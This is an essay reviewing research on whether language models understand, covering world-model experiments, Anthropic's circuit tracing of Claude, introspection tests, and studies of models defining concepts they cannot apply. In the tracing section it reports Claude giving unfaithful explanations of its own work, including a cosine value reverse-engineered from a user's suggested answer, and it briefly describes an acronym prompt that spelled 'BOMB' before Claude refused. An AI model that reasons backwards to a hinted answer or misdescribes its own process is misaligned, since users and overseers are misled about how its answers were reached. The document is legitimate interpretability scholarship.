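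| Training data | Same place or board: passed | Different places or boards: telling continuations found | Valid results with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Random Othello | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest-route network handled detours very poorly. With no detours, 99 percent of its routes were valid, but a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn reduced this to 69 percent. Its training sequences averaged about 40 tokens, so only around a third of routes would have included a detour, and most of those seem to have failed.

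The scores are weaker evidence against the networks trained on shortest routes than they appear to be. Those networks learned to avoid legal but inefficient turns, so the second test partly penalises them for doing what they were trained to do. The first test also gives them wandering routes unlike any in their training data. These objections don't apply to the random-walk network, which was trained on many such routes but still failed the first test half the time.

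Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's directions implied. Their program started with the real junctions and added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The random-walk network's map had streets that were supposed to run northwest but went east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets between. When the researchers inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. The network's mistakes therefore don't look like random mistakes by a system with the right map.

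But the network behind this strange map also handled detours best. It still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns. A network can have a bad map in this sense and still navigate well, so the link between map quality and navigation seems looser than the study's headline findings suggest.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the tests, so the taxi study doesn't overturn the earlier result. It suggests that the training data matter a lot. In both domains, networks learned more of the structure from random sequences than from purposeful ones, probably because experts and efficient drivers never encounter most possible situations. The random sets were also larger, which may explain some of the difference, although the traffic network had over ten times as much data as the shortest-route network and did no better. Ordinary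 text is more like the purposeful sequences, but it is much more varied than taxi routes.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling apples and tides:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation, which relates the force between two bodies to their masses and the distance between them. They trained the network on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

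The researchers tested what the network learns easily by briefly retraining it on small new tasks and examining how it generalised from a few examples. If the network already tracked masses, distances and speeds, force should have been easy to learn, because it is a simple function of masses and distance. But the network predicted forces badly. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions, it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. The task was possible, because a simple method given the true masses, positions and speeds led to Newton's law every time.

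Vafa and colleagues describe the network as behaving as if it used a different law for each sample. The evidence supports their negative finding better than it supports this description. A formula search always returns a formula, so when the predictions are poor it may return a strange one that corresponds to nothing in the network. It is also unclear why the network should have learned about forces. The simulated planets did not affect each other, so ellipses were enough to predict everything in the training data.

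Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, and it never learned their order well. Liu's team found that the trained network represented a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud. Gravitational force depends on distance, so a network that can't measure distance has little chance of finding the law of gravity.

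The researchers trained new networks on plain coordinates and added small random errors to past positions so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. When a network had 100 past positions, its internal activity contained the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. With just two positions, the pattern reversed. Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one using Newton's physics, but too few to fit an ellipse. The network with the longer history made better predictions, even though it represented the force less accurately.

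Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. Their evidence for a Newtonian network comes only from probes, and they did not intervene on the network to test whether it uses the force. They also kept the strength of the sun's gravity the same in every example, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which is much easier to encode than a law with varying masses.

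### What counts as a world model

In the Othello experiments, a world model is an internal state that matches the current board position and that the network uses. Othello-GPT has one by this definition. In the taxi study, a world model must be globally coherent, meaning that the network's predictions at a place must be the same whichever route led there. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games meets this standard almost perfectly, but the championship version and the taxi networks don't. The orbit study adds the requirement that the world model guide the network's learning on new tasks.

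When Vafa and colleagues applied this last standard to Othello, the results were mixed. They retrained networks to output the whole board, and the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right moves. The researchers suggest that the networks recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. Such a board is inaccurate but adequate for what the network learned to do. However, earlier training on move lists helped a great deal with new questions about the board. When asked which colour had more discs, a network with this training got 96 percent right, against 75 percent for a network without it.

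Another definition of a world model requires that a system can plan with it. A reactive system uses its current state only to choose the next output. To plan, it has to update the state for moves it hasn't made yet and compare the results. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that successful game-playing programs such as MuZero learn a function that does this update, taking a state and an action and returning the next state. Ordinary language models have little need to learn such a function, because they can look back at every earlier token and don't have to compress the past into a summary.

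Teoh and colleagues added a second training goal, which was to predict the network's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if a network met both goals perfectly, its internal state would contain all the information from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. In their experiments, the extra goal improved planning and made the internal states more compact. Othello-GPT's training gave it no comparable reason to plan, because finding a legal move doesn't require looking ahead. The taxi network trained on shortest routes produced what looked like plans, but if it had really been comparing routes, it should have coped better with a single wrong turn.

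Global coherence seems too strict a requirement for having a world model. People misjudge angles and distances in cities they have lived in for years, yet few would say these people lack a mental map. Recovering from a detour is a better test because it shows whether the representation is accurate enough for the situations a navigator is likely to meet. The network trained on random walks passes that test, even though its map contains impossible streets.

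### Models trained on ordinary text

There is less evidence for models trained on ordinary text, because researchers know less about what their internal states should match. Liu and colleagues note that Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes in 2024 to read a rough map of the world from a language model's internal activity. The probes alone don't show that the model uses this map.

In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it accepted the same further statements for both in only 21 percent of cases. The best model scored 53 percent. The models explained their reasoning before each answer, and a single disagreement over five further statements counted as a failure, so occasional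 errors could explain some of the low scores.

The orbit study included a small test of OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to work out the force at the others. They were told that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text contained a great deal about Newton's law. The models may have failed to recognise the problem rather than lacked the knowledge of gravity to solve it. They are now old, and their results can't settle what newer models represent. Intervening on a text-trained model's internal activity would be more informative, and Anthropic researchers have done this with Claude.

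## Tracing Claude's internal computations: what happens between question and answer

Probes like those in the Othello experiments can find only what researchers have thought to look for. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a method for finding intermediate steps without guessing them in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

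### A substitute model with readable parts

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes the information at each token. Researchers can record every neuron's activity, but single neurons had seemed hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept over many of them.

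Anthropic's team therefore trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using units that are easier to interpret, called features. The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Training penalized it for departing from the original neurons' output (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). It also penalized the number and strength of active features, which pushed the network to use only a hundred or so at each token. The researchers then labelled a feature by reading passages that activate it. If these are mostly about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

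For a particular prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature pushes on the later ones. The push from feature s to feature t is:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the first feature is, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. In an invented example, a Dallas feature with an activity of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 would add 2 to the input of a Texas feature. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the program keeps only the most influential features and maps how they affect each other and the answer.

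The map describes the substitute, which might reach the same answer in a different way than Claude does. To check the map, the researchers intervene on Claude itself by suppressing or replacing the activity that corresponds to a group of features.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities or identified the state first, and the map showed both routes. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

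When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California ones, found by running the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

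The label "Texas" only roughly describes the intermediate step. One of the features grouped under it responds to text about Texas law and government, which has little to do with finding the state's capital.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Claude can look for a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, even though it writes one token at a time. When it had to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

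Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude write a line that ended in "habit". The same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect. The features also influenced words before the rhyme, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. One altered line ended with "a timid hare" instead, which suggests that the features represented something about the animal as well as the word.

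The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always choose its rhyme in advance or the substitute missed some of the features. The planning is also limited. Claude had two candidate endings and wrote towards one of them, but the experiment doesn't show that it compared the lines each would lead to.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

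Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude in English, French and Chinese to complete a sentence with the opposite of "small". Much of the computation used the same features in all three languages, including features for smallness, oppositeness and largeness. Separate features tracked which language was in use and helped select the right word at the end.

When the team replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in each of the three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. So Claude doesn't just store separate phrases for each language. But English seems to be the default, because the shared features tend to have stronger direct connections to English words.

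The synonym swap worked only at about four times the features' normal activity or higher, and the researchers used six times. Raising a feature's activity that far above normal can show what a network is able to do with the feature without showing how much it matters in normal use. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified maps.

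### 36 + 59

Claude used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other worked out that the last digit was exactly 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

The last-digit step is a small lookup table, like the addition table that children memorise. Claude also uses it where nobody has asked for a sum. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence of a general ability than the correct answer to 36 + 59, which Claude could have memorised.

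When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the map for this conversation showed the same approximate and exact paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people describe the schoolbook method, while its own way of adding developed as training adjusted the weights.

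In a more troubling example, the researchers gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and told it that somebody had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the map showed that it had reached this number by working backwards from 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's working changed to fit them. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude did the calculation it described, and a wrong suggestion didn't change its final answer.

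These cases count against treating a model's explanation as a record of how it reached an answer. They are weaker evidence about whether it understands addition, since people can recognise a face without being able to describe how they do it.

### Asking Claude about an injected thought

Claude's reports about itself sometimes reflect its actual internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2025, describes tests of such reports against a known internal state. The researchers recorded a model's activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text. They then told the model that they might inject a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and injected the thought by adding the difference to its activity. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected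 pattern and connected it with loudness or shouting.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time, and only at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the commercial models never reported an injected thought, so the successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses. The researchers asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, and answering that requires more than writing the injected word. If they had injected "love" and asked what the model was thinking about, the injection might have just pushed it to write "love". Even when a model names the concept correctly, other details in its report may be made up, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

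In another experiment, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When they asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. But when they also injected the internal activity for "bread" at an earlier point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity and not just on the written conversation.

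Large open models also detect injections, but they can notice that something is wrong without identifying it, and they then tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Noticing a disturbance is easier than describing an ordinary calculation. A July 2026 paper listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed of Anthropic's research found that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its representations, while far more of its processing is automatic. If the paths that add 36 and 59 are automatic, Claude could report accurately on some things and still describe its arithmetic incorrectly.

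### How far to trust the maps

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the successes they published as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how Claude usually works. The Dallas result shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can identify a state as a step toward naming its capital, but not how often the model answers such questions by a shortcut.

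The substitute is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a small experimental model with 18 layers, and it predicted the same next token as the model in half of the cases. The test excluded the easiest predictions, and the figure doesn't apply to Claude, but it shows how much a substitute can miss. When the team maps a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the substitute's output match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret these corrections. The maps also treat Claude's attention as fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. In the French example, the method couldn't detect an important link between "opposite" and "large" because the link ran through attention.

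These problems affect the maps more than the interventions. Claude itself answered "Sacramento", so the researchers had found something in it that acts like a choice of state, even if the map left out much of the surrounding calculation.

In 2026, research on single neurons weakened the original reason for building a substitute for them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's activity as compactly as learned features can, and traced calculations directly through them. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of the neurons in an older model.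 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also argues that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict their activity.

Anthropic's fellowship programme produced similar evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in an open Llama model responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

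If this holds up, researchers can trace the model itself instead of a substitute that may compute the answer differently. The Qwen and Llama results don't confirm the 2025 maps, because they come from different models. Even if individual neurons are readable, a calculation may still involve many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, but about twenty times as many in total.

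Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on more immediate safety problems. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written output reveals less about how it reached an answer.

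### Concepts, facts and principles

Claude's internal computations matter a great deal on a model-based account of understanding, which requires the right internal representation, though someone with an ability-based account may find them irrelevant. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three levels, each with its own kind of evidence.

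Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. One example is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to indirect descriptions and to pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge.

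The bridge feature, like Othello-GPT's board, counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. Beckmann and Queloz draw on the view that training gives internal states a function by selecting them for their effects. On this view, a state whose function is to represent the bridge is wrong when it responds to something else. This account is reasonable, but the feature's function might only be to predict words about the bridge.

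To understand the state of the world, a network has to connect concepts into facts, such as by linking the Golden Gate Bridge with San Francisco, and sometimes update those facts as they change. For fixed facts, Beckmann and Queloz cite experiments in which the neuron blocks added stored information once the model had identified a subject. For changing facts, they rely on Othello-GPT and its internal representation of the board.

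At the highest level, a system grasps a principle that unifies many facts. The best example is a one-layer network that Neel Nanda and other researchers trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

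The researchers found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and to add the angles with formulas from trigonometry, including:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Angles wrap around by themselves, so the network needed no separate step to subtract 113. It did the calculation at five frequencies, because at a single low frequency the right answer scored only slightly higher than its neighbours. The training also penalised large weights, which favoured a compact method over a big table. The network started out like LOOK-UP and ended up much more like EQUATION.

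This is strong evidence that a network can discover a principle, but the network did only clock arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz point out that large models also use repeating patterns when they add. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59 is less tidy because it combines rough estimates with a memorised table.

### A committee of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz think this untidiness is typical. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. When Claude completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one path makes sports in general more likely answers because the prompt mentions a sport, while another makes basketball more likely because of Jordan's name. Unreliable mechanisms can also override reliable ones. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but models are still less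 likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations."

Lindsey and colleagues found that, in one case, Claude wrote a word without first representing its meaning. They asked it to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. Separate features identified the initials and together produced "BOMB", but nothing in the map combined them into the idea of a bomb before Claude wrote the word. Claude started to answer and refused only in the next sentence. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb as soon as the word appeared, Claude could refuse immediately. The critics' description of a model stitching text together is close to right in this case, although the same model identified Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin" to another question.

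According to Beckmann and Queloz, people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many things. They regard this preference for simple explanations as a mark of mature understanding and a reason to trust it. A language model may contain a sound principle, but no one can tell from its good answers whether it used that principle or a collection of shortcuts.

The contrast with people seems right about science but too favorable to everyday thinking. Someone who adds 36 and 59 may also estimate the answer, recall that 6 plus 9 is 15 and check that the result looks plausible. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too. The important difference is whether a system can detect when its methods conflict and prioritize the better one. Claude did this too late in the bomb example.

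### Mechanism without grounding or experience

Critics who require grounding can accept the results of every intervention and still deny that Claude understands. Swapping Texas for California shows that an internal state correctly connects "Dallas" with "Austin", but "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" are all words in a text. The bridge feature is harder to dismiss because it also responds to pictures, though a picture still falls short of direct experience of the bridge.

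There is some evidence that language models make particular mistakes because they lack experience of the world. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, the person should expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, GPT-3.5 still tended to answer as if the person couldn't see inside. Later researchers found that spelling out what transparency implies removed many of these errors. They concluded that the models often had trouble with the physical situation, not with the idea that people have beliefs. Since text can supply the missing fact, these errors don't show that a model needs to see to learn it.

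This kind of research can't answer the objection from experience. A map could trace every step from the word "tickle" to a sensible answer without showing whether Claude feels anything. The introspection experiments don't settle it either, because they test whether a report depends on an internal state, and it could depend on that state whether or not Claude experiences anything.

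## Models that can define a concept but fail to use it

Exams cover a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject, but students who do well on them get credit for understanding it. AI developers report their models' scores on many of the same exams. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argued that a good score is much weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student.

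### Why a short exam works on people

A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. People's misunderstandings tend to be few and consistent, so a handful of questions can rule them out. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways no person does, it might answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept.

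Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which the following holds for every interpretation f that a person might have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly understands the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers them correctly but its interpretation of the concept still differs from the correct one, f*. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

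In the main example from Mancoridis and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does. GPT-4o chose "soft", but when the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

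GPT-4o's other answers rule out two reasons a person might write "soft": not knowing the scheme and thinking the two words rhymed. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so the neighbouring lines may have influenced the choice. A hurried person could make the same mistake, though most would notice it when rereading the poem.

The formal argument is sound, but it depends on which questions form a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues mainly used one, a request to define the concept. Many students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a reliable keystone for people either. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring models to classify several examples correctly to pass. The models' later answers were only modestly better under this stricter test.

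### Thirty-two concepts

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Published failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
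|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate | Invent a game with a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing scores 1.

Some of the tasks required much more than understanding the concept. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. To show that it could use this idea, a model had to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs with exactly the requested number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. Someone who understood Pareto optimality could still make a mistake without scratch paper. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task, though they did much better at writing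 examples of psychological biases. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so these results are based on very few answers. The researchers judged that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they didn't measure how often people make them.

A model that fails these tasks might still have a wrong but stable idea of the concept, like the person who writes eight-syllable middle lines. To check this, the researchers asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify its own output. The average self-contradiction score was 0.22, which is again double the actual rate, so the models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so 32 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so less than 2 percent of the time.

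Keyon Vafa, who worked on both this study and the Manhattan taxi model, says in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* that he looks for a stable world model that also works in unfamiliar conditions. GPT-4o's contradictions count against it by that standard. But a consistent model can still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2 percent of the time but got roughly half of the editing tasks wrong.

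In a broader version of the test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. They also graded versions in which they had planted an error. The grades were wrong 31 percent of the time. In one question, one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the overall rate a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. However, the test counts a single careless grade as a misunderstanding, which seems too harsh.

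*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes the same gap in arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 could explain how to compare decimals, and gave a correct teaching example showing that 9.90 is greater than 9.11, but it didn't compare decimals reliably.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) found in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason at length can know a procedure but fail to carry it out. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

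To move n disks, the player first moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then:

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time. Its accuracy fell sharply from about eight disks, and every reasoning model scored near zero on larger puzzles. As the models neared the puzzle size at which they failed, they wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. They failed at about the same size when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

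Critics replied that the experiment measured how much a model could write without a mistake. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, and the models had to list every one. The table assumes ten tokens per move and shows a model's chance of finishing if it gets each move right 99 or 99.9 percent of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | No mistakes at 99% per move | No mistakes at 99.9% per move |
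|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so a list of moves for 15 disks would not have fit. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions from puzzles of that size, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller ones. On one 12-disk puzzle, Claude made a mistake before its fiftieth move, when it had used very little of its limit.

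The table also shows that accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden failure of reasoning. A model that makes a mistake on one move in a hundred will usually solve five disks and almost never solve ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for only the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks relabelled at random so a memorised answer wouldn't help. Accuracy fell with length roughly as it would if small random errors accumulated. But Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve, which suggests that its error rate per move wasn't constant.

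Another reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and other models had very high accuracy on 15 disks when they could write a short program that prints the moves instead of listing them. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they may have memorised the program. Still, the result fits well with Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm made no difference, because the models already had the procedure but struggled to carry out hundreds of steps one by one.

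Some of the critics' complaints concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles Apple set have no solution. A boat for three can't take six or more pairs across without breaking the rule, so failing those puzzles isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

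But Claude also failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake after about four, so neither length nor impossibility explains the failure. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues that River Crossing requires a search among possible moves, while anyone who knows the Hanoi procedure can work out each move almost mechanically. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had seldom seen them in training. Both explanations seem plausible, but the second does more to weaken the claim that the models can reason generally.

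By November 2025, a system built from language models had solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly, according to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). This result is for the whole system, including the methods that organised the models' work, and a single model writing one long answer might still fail.

### What models get wrong in late 2026

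The 2025 failure rates can't be used to judge current models, some of which now prove new theorems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising. The questions come in 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill with different details.

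The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. These models averaged 86 percent on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent.

At least some of these errors are systematic. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it kept missing the same questions. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9 percent of questions and right all four times on 97.5 percent, so repeating a question rarely changed whether it answered correctly.

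Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying capability, because they solve at least one question in nearly every family. But one success in 16 tries is a lenient standard. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining mistakes look more like small, stable gaps than occasional slips. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

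About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects that partly hid each other. A model that miscounts a bunch of keys may understand counting but fail to tell the keys apart. Longer reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its consistency score rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones.

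In another 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose wording had changed, or accepted a false premise. These errors are closer to the failures that worried Mancoridis and colleagues. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

Their exam doesn't ask models to define anything, so it can't show whether the gap between definition and use has closed. Other studies from 2026 suggest that it persists in some settings:

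- *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on proofs in a simple but unfamiliar formal language. It credits them with a largely sound grasp of logic but finds that even the best ones had trouble turning it into rigorous proofs.
- *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on a game of market competition. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy roughly 30 percent of the time and carried it out once in 135 trials. The newer GPT-5-mini acted correctly more often, and under one set of instructions as often as it described the strategy correctly.
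- *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found weaknesses in judging definitions too. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. In some of them, the reasoning model filled in the missing part instead of noticing that it was missing.

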